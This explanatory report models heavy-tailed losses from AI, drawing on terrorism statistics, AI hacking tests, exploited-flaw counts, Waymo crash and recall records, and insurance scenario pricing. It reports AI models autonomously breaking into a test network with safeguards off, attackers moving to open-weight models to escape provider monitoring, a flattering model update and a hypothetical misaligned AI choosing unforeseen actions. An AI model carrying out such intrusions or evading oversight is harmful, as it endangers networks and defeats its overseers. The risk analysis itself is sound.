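A rival explanation is that the sizes of attacks depend on the sizes of the groups behind them. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (Clauset and Wiegel, 2009) extends a model of this kind by Johnson and colleagues.

1. A large, fixed number of people are willing to take part in terrorism, alone or in groups.
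2. Any two groups may merge. The chance is proportional to the product of their sizes, which is the number of possible relationships between their members.
3. Now and then a group falls apart into single individuals.
4. Every group is equally likely to attack, and the number of deaths is proportional to the size of the group.

In the long run, the number of groups with k members falls as k^(−5/2), so the tail exponent is a = 1.5. This value does not depend on how or why groups break up. Clauset and Wiegel cite an estimate of a = 1.4 ± 0.2 from 13,274 fatal attacks between 1968 and 2008, which is consistent with 1.5.

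The match depends heavily on the other assumptions. If the chance of merging were proportional to the product of the sizes raised to a power w, the exponent would be w + 1/2. If the chance of attacking were proportional to a group's size, the exponent would be 0.5. The model also fits the difference between countries poorly, because its exponent of 1.5 is about five standard errors above the 1.02 for the OECD. Assuming that deaths in rich countries rise roughly as group size to the power 1.5 would fix this, but then the exponent would no longer come from the model alone.

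In the planning model, if police doubled the interception rate, a would double and the largest attacks would become much rarer. In the merging model, breaking up groups twice as often would leave a at 1.5, though it could lower the size at which the power law stops. If AI made each member of a group as effective as ten people, every attack in the merging model would be ten times deadlier, but a would stay the same. In the tail, attacks that kill more than any given number of people would become 10^1.5, or about 32, times as common.

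A simpler explanation is that the sizes of attacks follow from the sizes of cities, but the evidence for it is weak. The populations of American cities have a tail exponent of 1.36, almost identical to the 1.38 for deaths in attacks. If terrorists chose cities at random and killed a fixed share of the people there, the two exponents would match. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch tested this by comparing the deaths in each attack with the population of the city. The correlation was only 0.2 ± 0.2 for deaths and 0.2 ± 0.1 for deaths and injuries together.

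A correlation of 0.2 means that a linear relationship with population would explain about 4% of the variation in deaths. This is good evidence against deaths being a fixed share of population, but weaker evidence that city size plays no role. Because the exponent a is below 2, the variance is infinite, so a few enormous attacks can largely determine the correlation. City size could also limit the worst possible attack without much affecting the typical one, as an organisation's size may do for data breaches.

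### If AI made planning more productive

If AI raised the severity growth rate by half, for example by doing work that a small group would otherwise need months to learn to do, and the interception rate stayed the same, the exponent would fall from 1.38 to 1.38/1.5 = 0.92. Since 2,749 is about 229 times 12, the chance that an attack with at least 12 deaths kills 2,749 or more would rise from 229^(−1.38) to 229^(−0.92). The table gives this chance for several combinations.

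| Severity growth rate | Interception rate | a | Chance of at least 2,749 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 1.38 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Up by half | Unchanged | 0.92 | 1 in 148 |
| Up by half | Up by a quarter | 1.15 | 1 in 520 |
| Up by half | Up by half | 1.38 | 1 in 1,800 |
| Unchanged | Up by half | 2.07 | 1 in 77,000 |

In the second row, an attack on that scale is about 12 times as likely as before. This understates the total increase, because plots would also reach 12 deaths sooner, so more of them would get that far. If a were below 1, the mean number of deaths would be infinite without a cutoff. Attackers who timed their attacks to maximise expected deaths would also have a reason to wait, which they don't have when a is 1.38.

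If defenders gained as much as attackers, as in the fourth row, the tail would stay the same only if interception alone makes long plots rare. Suppose instead that half of the 1.38 comes from attackers' preference for quick attacks, and that AI doesn't change this preference. Raising g and s by half would then lower a to 0.69 + 0.69/1.5 = 1.15, making an attack with at least 2,749 deaths about 3.5 times as likely. To keep the tail unchanged, defenders would have to improve faster than attackers.

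Companies that provide AI models can raise the interception rate by refusing dangerous requests and reporting suspicious users. They can't do this when attackers use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. If provider monitoring accounted for a third of all interceptions, attackers who moved to an equally capable open-weight model would lower a from 1.38 to 0.92, as would a 50% increase in the growth rate.

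### AI that breaks into networks

The public evidence on both rates is much better for hacking than for physical attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks to test whether AI models can break into them unaided. On 1 December 2026 it published results for its hardest network yet, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI reported that in April the best model had finished a smaller, weakly defended network in only 3 of 10 attempts.

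Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours and $429. GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and $168, and its fastest run lasted 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

A faster attack gives defenders less time to notice it. If defenders detected and stopped intrusions at a constant rate of 5% an hour, 12% of attacks lasting 42.6 hours would succeed, compared with 46% of attacks lasting 15.4 hours. The faster model would succeed almost four times as often against the same defenders.

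These results do not show the value of s. Nobody was defending the network during the tests, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). AISI also switched off the safeguards that would normally block such work. These safeguards work only on models that their developers control. Earlier in 2026, AISI found that open-weight models, which trailed those models in hacking ability by 6 to 10 months in 2025, had narrowed the gap. It cautions that this does not show whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps.

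### Whether defenders are keeping up

AI also finds flaws for defenders to fix. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 software flaws published in 2026 by 13 November. Another service counted 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, a share that has stayed steady.

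If attackers exploit a steady share of flaws, the number they exploit doubles when the number of flaws doubles. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. If the 1.4% share applies to the whole year up to mid-November, the total had reached about 1,400 by then, so exploitation must have sped up sharply after June. The American government's list of exploited flaws suggests a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports that additions to that list rose 37% in a year, while published flaws rose 105%.

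Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, gives VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year in more detail.

| Measure | Earlier | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Newly exploited flaws as a share of newly published ones | 2.7% (second half of 2023) | 1.4% |
| Flaws exploited within 31 days of publication | 194 (2025 comparison) | about 200 |
| Median time from publication to known exploitation | 120 days (2025) | 80 days |

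So the typical delay between publication and exploitation was shorter, but attackers were not exploiting many more flaws soon after publication. Garrity also found that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI's help, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all flaws. He warns that exploitation often comes months or years after publication, so the numbers for recent flaws will rise.

These counts don't measure losses. One flaw in a widely used program, such as the single flaw that WannaCry relied on, may do more damage than a thousand obscure ones.

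British officials have become more worried over the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that attacks had not risen to match the record number of fixes. By late November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It added that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. This suggests that attacks are becoming more frequent and faster, but the tail need not be getting heavier. If AI doubled the number of attacks of every size, a would stay the same.

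Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that attackers will gain more from AI than defenders because defenders cannot yet use it as freely. A company that lets an AI system change its network automatically risks breaking its own services, while an attacker can fail many times and keep trying. If he is right, g will rise faster than s for hacking, at least for a while. The evidence so far shows that attackers' capabilities have grown much more than their actual attacks have.

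### When the attacker wants money

According to NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI makes attackers faster and more efficient but is unlikely to change what they want. Many want money, which changes the tail of the loss distribution.

A thief can take only what a victim has. If thieves usually took a fixed share of their victims' assets, the losses would have the same exponent as the assets. The sizes of organisations have an exponent of about 1, so ransoms proportional to size would also have an exponent of about 1. If ransoms grew only as the square root of size, the exponent would be about 2. The cutoff would be the most that any single victim could pay, unless the thief could rob many victims at once.

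People who want to cause damage do not face this limit. NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage, though it could hardly have earned its creators much in ransoms. An attack for money can also cost society far more than the attacker collects, for instance when it shuts down a hospital.

Thieves also have a reason to avoid attention. Suppose the possible haul grows at a monthly rate g while a thief prepares, and the monthly chance of capture rises with the size of the haul. The thief maximizes the expected haul by waiting until the chance of capture reaches g. If that chance is 10% at $1 million and rises by 10 percentage points with each tenfold increase in the haul, a thief whose possible haul grows by 30% a month should stop at $100 million.

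If every thief had the same skill and faced the same risk, successful thefts would cluster around the best stopping point and the tail would be thin. But a small improvement in skill could raise that point a lot. If AI raised the growth rate from 30% to 40% a month, it would rise from $100 million to $1 billion. Thieves working for a government that protects them may have little reason to stop, because a larger theft hardly raises their chance of arrest.

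Cheaper attacks could also add many small losses. At the 5% hourly detection rate used earlier, running GPT-6 Astra costs about $3,600 per successful attack, and running GPT-6.2 Astra costs about $360. At the lower cost, thieves could profit from victims who previously had too little to be worth attacking. The average theft might shrink even as the total stolen rose, and the largest thefts would still depend on how much the richest victims held and how well they protected it.

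Records of ransom payments and cryptocurrency thefts could show which of these effects matters most. If victims' assets determine the tail, dividing each loss by the victim's assets should make the tail much thinner. If fear of capture determines it, thefts by independent criminals, but not those by state-backed groups, should cluster below a certain size. Ransom payments alone would be misleading because they leave out victims who refused to pay and the cost of the disruption.

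## Robotaxi crashes and harms that stay small and independent

A typical car crash is unintentional, and a crash in Phoenix does not cause one in Atlanta. Each crash can hurt only the people near the vehicles involved. Losses like these should have a thin tail, and driverless taxi crashes are among the best publicly documented examples for any AI system. But the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so one fault can put all of them at risk.

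### Crash rates for Waymo's driverless cars

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The human rates come from police reports and are weighted toward the places where Waymo drives most. Rates in the table are per million miles.

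| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate (95% interval) | Human rate | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 (0.58 to 0.78) | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 (0.23 to 0.37) | 1.61 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 (0.002 to 0.03) | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

The counts and intervals are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, using the same exact Poisson method Waymo uses for its own crash rates. The calculation treats the human rates as exact, which makes little difference because they are based on billions of miles. The comparison method comes from three papers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, the latest of which covers Waymo's first 56.7 million miles.

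The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent group funded by American insurers, also found a large reduction in crashes. It examined about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024, removed duplicate reports and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes, so its 95% interval is about 59% to 75% from chance alone, and the researchers' judgements add further uncertainty. The reduction was 35% in San Francisco and 76% in Phoenix.

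Insurance claims are a third measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a study in which 25.3 million driverless miles led to nine property damage claims and two injury claims, respectively 88% and 92% fewer than for human drivers.

Most of the crashes are also mild. In 41% of those that Waymo must report, excluding crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph. But three serious crashes are too few to show how the worst ones vary in size, and Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles. The comparison also leaves out freeways, where speeds are higher. The argument for a thin tail therefore rests on what one car can physically do. It might hurt dozens of people by hitting a crowded bus stop, but not thousands.

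### Why many small harms give a predictable total

Suppose a taxi service gives a million rides a year, and each ride independently has a one-in-a-million chance of harming someone. The average is one harm a year, and the number of harms N closely follows a Poisson distribution:

P(N = n) = e^(−1) / n!

Summing this probability over all n ≥ 10 gives about 1.1 × 10^(−7), so ten or more harms occur in about one year in 9 million.

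If the cost of each harm is limited, a large total cost requires many harms. With a limit of $10 million per harm, the total can exceed $90 million only in a year with at least ten harms. The chance of such a total is therefore at most 1 in 9 million, however costs are distributed below the limit. Without the limit, a single harm could cost more than $90 million.

The total becomes easier to predict as the service grows. With a billion rides a year, the average is 1,000 harms and the standard deviation is √1,000, or about 32. The number of harms stays within 10% of its average in about 998 years out of 1,000, so an insurer can set a price with some confidence. If losses followed a power law with an exponent below 1, the average loss would not become steadier as the number of losses grew.

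The same million rides could also share one fault. In this example, each year there is a 1-in-10,000 chance that a faulty update harms 1% of the rides, which is 10,000 harms.

| | Independent harms only | With the shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average harms per year | 1 | 2 |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 100 |
| Chance of ten or more harms in a year | 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 |

The shared fault causes as much harm on average as all the independent accidents together, but a decade of operation would almost certainly show no sign of it. An insurer who set a price from those ten years would charge about half the expected loss. Data from more rides in the same decade would not help, because the update fails either for all of them or for none. The losses are nearly always close to zero and very occasionally close to 10,000, with almost nothing in between, so they do not follow a power law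 either.

Shared software can make the annual total of harm vary widely even without a disaster. Jang treats insurance claims as Poisson counts but lets the underlying rate differ between software versions, because each release changes the risk suddenly. Suppose the natural logarithm of the rate varies between releases with a standard deviation of 0.5, which is plausible under Jang's model before any data are used. A release one standard deviation worse than the median then causes 1.65 times as many crashes. If the fleet runs one release all year, the standard deviation of the annual total is at least 53% of its average, however many miles the cars drive, compared with 3% for 1,000 independent harms.

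### Faults that every car shares

Waymo's recall filings describe several faults of this kind. These recalls change the software or limit where the cars may drive, without requiring a workshop visit. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, covers 3,871 cars that could enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Five did so in Phoenix on 19 April 2026. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

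Independent errors would hardly ever cluster like this. Even if the fleet had averaged one such entry a day, seven or more would fall on the same day only about once in 33 years.

Waymo had updated every car by 29 June, but it recorded eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. It released another update on 6 November to keep cars away from closed lanes, but three more cars entered one three days later (Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). California barred the cars from its freeways starting 11 November (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways everywhere and recalled what appears to be its whole fleet of 4,488 cars (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Waymo said that none of the autumn incidents had caused a collision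 or an injury.

A fault involving school buses may also have continued after Waymo's fix. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. NHTSA is investigating whether the fix failed. A company that controls every copy of its software can update them all within days, but this limits the damage only if the update works. Keeping the cars off freeways was cruder than rewriting the software but more dependable.

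Waymo responded faster to a fault involving floods. On 20 April 2026 an empty car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, detected the water and carried on at reduced speed. All 3,791 recalled cars had the same flaw. That same day, Waymo restricted where and when they could drive, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

A flaw present in every car causes harm only when something triggers it, and the flood and freeway cases differ in how many cars met the trigger at once. If cars meet flooded roads one at a time, the harms look independent, and the company can act after the first. The total harm is then roughly the rate of harm multiplied by the time the company takes to notice and respond. If hundreds of cars meet the trigger within an hour, most of the harm may be done before anyone understands the first report.

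### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but they sent so many requests that a backlog built up, and some cars blocked the road while they waited.

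A small rise in demand can cause such a backlog. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute. They can just keep up with 19 a minute, but if 25 a minute arrive, 300 requests are waiting after an hour and a new one waits 15 minutes. Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it had for each car, so outsiders can't work out how close it was to this limit before the backlog formed.

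Waymo's data show 1,593 stoppages during the outage, according to The Voice of San Francisco. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* says each lasted at least two minutes. The county transportation authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* instead reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That figure probably comes from the same data, with stops misread as cars, because Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

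People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of which had caused the power cut.

The damage stayed small partly because the cars usually failed by stopping, and a stationary car is much less dangerous than a moving one. Waymo also limited it by suspending the service, telling its cars to pull over and bringing them back to their depots in waves. And the outage covered only one part of one city.

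Stopping is sensible when one car can't handle a situation, but it can be harmful when hundreds of cars do it at once. The harm also reached people nowhere near a Waymo, such as the patient waiting for the ambulance. Axios points out that frozen robotaxis could block rescuers after an earthquake or during a large fire. The loss would then depend on the disaster as well as the cars, and an upper limit based on the people near each vehicle would be far too low.

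The size of the fleet still sets a limit on direct harm. If an update caused an injury crash in each of the 4,488 cars, that would be about 25 times the number of injury crashes in all 271.3 million miles. Nothing close to this has happened. But the limit rises with every car the company adds, even if crashes per mile keep falling.

### AI harms that only look like crashes

Many AI errors affect one person at a time, just as a crash affects one street. Whether the errors are independent of each other depends on what caused them.

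| AI error | When it resembles a crash | When many occur together |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong answer to one user | An odd wording or an unusual situation confused the model | Thousands of people ask about something the model has learned wrongly |
| A mistaken medical reading | One blurred or ambiguous scan | An update or a new type of scanner causes the same error in many hospitals |
| A security flaw in a program written by AI | The flaw is peculiar to that program | The model repeats the flaw in many programs and an attacker looks for it |
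| An agent deletes one company's files | The company had set up its permissions badly | A new version of the model misreads a common command |

A model that reads a million scans a year and gets one in 1,000 wrong makes 1,000 mistakes, give or take about 32 if the errors are independent. If an update then makes it misread one in five scans from one type of scanner that supplies 2% of them, it makes 4,000 more. These mistakes are spread over hospitals that have no contact with one another, and to each hospital they would look like ordinary, isolated errors.

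Harms from other AI systems can also take longer to notice than robotaxi crashes. A car records its own collisions, and the law requires the company to report them. A patient may not learn for a year that an AI system missed a tumour, and someone who follows bad advice from a chatbot may never connect it with the harm. A shared fault in such a system can last much longer than a fault in a car, so it can do more harm in total even if each error is no worse. OpenAI began to withdraw the flattering GPT-4o update within days because many users noticed the change in tone, but a subtle medical error would produce no such noticeable change.

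### Conditions for a thin tail

Losses from an AI system should have a thin tail if all four of these conditions hold.

- **Bounded loss per use.** One use can harm only a few people or cost at most a known sum. Spending caps and narrow permissions help to ensure this.
- **Independent causes.** No update, supplier, outside event or team of support staff can make many uses fail together.
- **No spreading.** One failure does not cause others, as it does with a worm or an error that agents pass on.
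- **No opponent.** Nobody is searching for the rare input that causes harm in order to repeat it on purpose.

Strictly speaking, spreading and opponents are both ways for independence to fail, but they need separate checks because ordinary use may not reveal either. Robotaxis nearly meet the first condition and only partly meet the second. If an attacker gained control of the update system, they would fail to meet the fourth as well.

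Incident records can sometimes show that harms are not independent. If harms are independent and their rate is steady, the variance of the daily count equals its mean, so a much larger variance points to a shared cause like the freeway fault. A fault with a 1-in-10,000 chance of occurring each year doesn't affect the counts until it occurs. To find such a fault beforehand, engineers have to list everything the copies have in common and ask what would happen if each item failed.

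## Estimating the tail of AI losses from several mechanisms

Most AI systems are exposed to more than one of these processes. A company's agents may make small, independent mistakes every day, and on rare occasions a malicious instruction may spread between them or a faulty update may reach every customer. An estimate of the largest losses has to combine these processes, and the rarest one can have the largest effect on the result.

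### Mixtures of common and rare losses

Suppose 99% of losses have a tail exponent a of 2 and the other 1% have a = 0.7, with the same minimum size x_min. The chance that a loss exceeds x is then

P(X > x) = 0.99 · (x / x_min)^(-2) + 0.01 · (x / x_min)^(-0.7)

The two terms are equal when (x / x_min)^1.3 = 99, or at about 34 times the minimum. Most losses above that size are of the rare kind.

| Size of loss | Chance if all losses had a = 2 | Chance in the mixture | Share from the rare kind |
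|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times x_min | 1 in 100 | 1 in 84 | 17% |
| 100 times x_min | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 80% |
| 1,000 times x_min | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 12,400 | 99% |

A record of past losses may not reveal this, because only about 1 loss in 600 exceeds 34 times the minimum. If an analyst fitted a single power law to a very large sample from the mixture, the maximum-likelihood exponent would be 1.96, and distinguishing that from 2 would take more than 11,000 losses. With an exponent of 1.96, the analyst would estimate that a loss 1,000 times the minimum is more than 60 times rarer than it is. Fitting only the larger losses would help only if the record were long enough to contain many of them.

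The rare kind of loss may also have a larger minimum size, as losses from a failure at a major model provider would. If the minimum for this 1% of losses were ten times x_min, they would make up half of all losses above that size.

### Uncertainty about the exponent

Uncertainty about a has a similar effect. Suppose an analyst gives even odds to a = 1 and a = 2. The chance that a loss exceeds 1,000 times the minimum is half of 1 in 1,000 plus half of 1 in a million, or about 1 in 2,000. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that a is 1. Averaging the exponents instead of the probabilities would give a = 1.5 and a chance of 1 in 32,000, which is far too low.

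Unlike in a mixture, only one of these exponents is right, and data can help show which. If the next 20 losses are all below ten times the minimum, the probability that a = 1 falls from 50% to 13%, and the chance of a loss at least a thousand times the minimum falls to about 1 in 7,700. After 100 such losses, that chance would be close to 1 in a million.

In practice a could be any positive number. Suppose the analyst starts by treating each doubling of a as equally plausible, then observes n losses. Let S be the sum of ln(x_i / x_min), as in the maximum-likelihood formula. The chance that the next loss exceeds x is

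P(X > x) = (1 + ln(x / x_min) / S)^(-n)

With 20 losses and a best estimate of a = 1, S is 20. A thousandfold loss then has a chance of about 1 in 380 instead of 1 in 1,000, and a millionfold loss about 1 in 36,000 instead of 1 in a million. For large enough losses, this curve falls more slowly than any power law, so the mean is infinite whatever the 20 losses were, unless something caps the losses.

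### What caps the losses

The table shows the mean loss when x_min is $1 million and any loss that would have gone past the cap stops there.

| a | Mean with a cap of $1 billion | Mean with a cap of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | $24 million | $208 million |
| 1 | $7.9 million | $14.8 million |
| 1.4 | $3.3 million | $3.5 million |
| 2 | $2 million | $2 million |

At a = 0.7, raising the cap from 1,000 to a million times the minimum multiplies the mean by almost nine. At a = 1.4, the same change barely affects the mean. In the mixture above, the rare 1% of losses account for 11% of the expected loss with the lower cap and just over half with the higher one.

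For AI, the cap may be the money an agent can reach, the number of agents that would obey a malicious instruction, or the number of people who use one provider. These quantities are much easier to determine than *a*. A company can look up how much its agents may spend in a day, and it can lower that limit.

Indirect damage is harder to cap. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the American economy several trillion dollars over five years. One reason is that insurers might suddenly withdraw cover, as they did for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when major construction projects stopped and airlines were grounded. A cap based on the number of machines or users would miss most of this loss. For a pandemic started with AI's help, the only firm cap might be the world's population.

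Some caps limit what a company or insurer pays without limiting the harm. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and an insurer owes no more than its policies promise. Victims or governments bear the rest, so an estimate of the mean loss should specify whose losses it covers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) discusses "judgment-proof" companies, whose possible liabilities exceed their assets. These companies have too little reason to prevent the largest losses because they would not bear the full cost.

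### Whether this makes every unfamiliar risk look dangerous

An obvious objection is that a regulator who took this reasoning literally would have to ban a new kind of kettle as well as AI. When the exponent is unknown, the formula gives an infinite mean for both, whether there have been 20 losses or 20,000.

*Dark Speculation* treats this danger as real. It defines a "red line event" as a catastrophe whose expected cost would lead a regulator to prohibit or delay AI, and it considers what happens if anxiety leads people to overestimate how likely or severe such an event is. It also warns against adopting the strictest rules just because someone has imagined the end of the world.

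The best reply is that a heavy tail needs a process to produce it. The formula gives some weight to every exponent, however small, as if nobody knew anything about how the losses arise. But we know that a kettle can burn down a building and can't make kettles in other cities catch fire, so we can rule out very small exponents and put an upper limit on the loss before collecting any data. Nobody can rule out such small exponents in the same way for AI agents that share a model and exchange messages.

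Doubts about the process lower the estimate, but by less than one might expect. If the analyst gave a = 1 a chance of only 1% and a = 2 a chance of 99%, a thousandfold loss would have a chance of about 1 in 91,000, which is still 11 times the chance with a = 2 alone.

*Dark Speculation* proposes another safeguard, having one group write the scenarios and a separate group estimate their probabilities. The second group can then give a frightening story a very low probability. Separating the two tasks seems sensible, but the paper's mathematical case for it assumes that the estimators' errors shrink as the imagined disaster grows. People may well be worse at judging extreme events than ordinary ones.

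The objection is right about the precision of the results. The figure of 1 in 2,000 depends almost entirely on the even odds the analyst chose at the start. Anyone who uses such a figure needs to see those odds, and a separate answer for each assumption is often more informative.

### How much forecasts differ on the same data

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) estimated the probability that at least one terrorist attack as deadly as the one in New York on 11 September 2001, or deadlier, would occur between 1968 and 2007.

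1. They took a database of 13,274 deadly attacks and removed the New York attack.
2. They drew a new sample of the same size from the remaining attacks, allowing repeats.
3. They fitted a curve to the attacks in the sample that killed at least ten people, and calculated the chance of at least one attack as deadly as the one in New York.
4. They repeated this 10,000 times for each type of curve and averaged the results.

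They also made forecasts for 2012 to 2021, this time including the New York attack in the data, under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks a year.

| Curve | 1968–2007 (90% interval) | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2,000 a year | 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% (20% to 41%) | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% (12% to 27%) | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% (6% to 17%) | 4% | 19% | 64% |

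Their tests could not determine which curve fit best, even with roughly a thousand attacks. The power law had a = 1.4. When they also re-estimated the threshold for each sample, the power law's estimate rose to 35% and the interval widened to 18–67%.

The choice of curve changes the middle forecast by a factor of 2.4. Ten years without such an attack would hardly help to settle which curve is right, because that outcome would be only 1.5 times as likely under the lognormal as under the power law. The assumed number of attacks changes the forecast even more over the range considered. For AI, both the curve and the number of future events are uncertain.

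Clauset and Woodard also fitted a separate curve for each type of weapon and combined them, which raised the historical estimate to 56%, with an interval from 34% to 84%. The estimate rose because a single curve fitted to a mixture of attack types can miss the heavier tails of some of them. Explosives contributed the most to the estimate. Chemical and biological attacks have a very heavy tail but were so rare at every size that they added little.

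They chose not to average the curves into a single forecast, because averaging can hide disagreement about the tail and make the result look too precise. This is also a reason not to give a single headline probability for AI. Henderson and colleagues, by contrast, forecast cyber losses by extrapolating from one power law.

*Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) objects to predicting rare events from past history alone. Clauset and Woodard reply in *Rejoinder of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) that the sizes of attacks worldwide follow a very smooth curve. They take this as a sign that they can estimate the chance of large attacks from smaller ones. The argument is reasonable for terrorism, where the pattern survived 40 years of political change. AI has no comparable record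 of small losses, and the method assumes that the process that produces losses stays roughly the same.

### Borrowing a distribution from a similar technology

In *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, a separate paper from the one on thresholds, Perrier starts with the losses of a similar activity without AI and adds a small chance, such as 2%, of an extreme failure. The result is a mixture like the one above. The paper's example is a delivery business with three stages: forecasting demand, picking goods in a warehouse and delivering them.

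Perrier then simulates the whole business many times. In one version, the costs or delays at the three stages are correlated. In the other, each stage moves at random between working normally, failing slightly and failing badly. The table compares using no AI with using AI at every stage. The last column gives the expected shortfall, which is the average of the worst 5% of outcomes. The units are arbitrary and differ between the two versions.

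| Version | Use of AI | Mean | Exceeded in 5% of runs | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated stages | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Correlated stages | Every stage | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Random failures | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Random failures | Every stage | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

With correlated stages, AI lowers the mean loss and the loss exceeded in 5% of runs, but makes the worst outcomes worse. A manager who looked only at the first two measures would think AI had made the business safer. With random failures, AI makes all three measures worse. Perrier chose the numbers for illustration, so neither result is evidence about real warehouses, but together they show how much AI's effect on losses depends on how failures at different stages are connected.

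Perrier proposes updating the borrowed distribution as AI data arrive. This works quickly for ordinary delays, but if an extreme failure happens once in 10,000 uses, it takes about 30,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing one. In the meantime, experts choose the tail. If they gave it an exponent of 1 or less with no cap, the true expected shortfall would be infinite, and the simulated figure would tend to grow with the number of runs.

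### Writing scenarios and pricing them

*Dark Speculation* proposes estimating losses from hypothetical AI events by repeatedly running an exercise like the one the US government runs on terrorism insurance. In one year's version of that exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta, and insurers estimate what they would have to pay.

1. An agency writes a detailed account of one possible catastrophe.
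2. Underwriters, working separately, estimate how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The agency adds these estimates to those for events that have already happened, publishes the result and starts on a new scenario.

The losses can be modeled as a compound Poisson process, in which events arrive at random at a steady average rate and each causes a loss of random size. The expected loss per year is the rate multiplied by the average loss. Suppose underwriters expect a $1 billion event once in 10 years, a $10 billion event once in 50 years and a $100 billion event once in 250 years. These events add $100 million, $200 million and $400 million to the expected annual loss, for a total of $700 million. Each event is ten times larger than the previous one and five times rarer, which corresponds to a = 0.7. If the underwriters then think of a $1 trillion event that they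 expect once in 1,250 years, it adds $800 million a year, more than the other three combined.

This is a good argument for writing scenarios, because leaving out one event can more than halve the estimate. It also shows a weakness in the paper, which assumes that the average loss is finite. That is false for a power law whose exponent *a* is 1 or less, unless losses are capped. The paper's variance formulas require *a* to be above 2 or losses to be capped. The underwriters would therefore have to agree on the largest possible loss for their totals to be meaningful.

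The paper discusses other limits. Real catastrophes may come in clusters, for example after someone discovers a new way to attack AI systems. Writers may prefer dramatic or familiar stories. An AI system with harmful goals might choose actions that nobody had imagined, so the paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret. But secrecy would make it harder for outsiders to check the estimates.

### How insurers avoid needing the exponent

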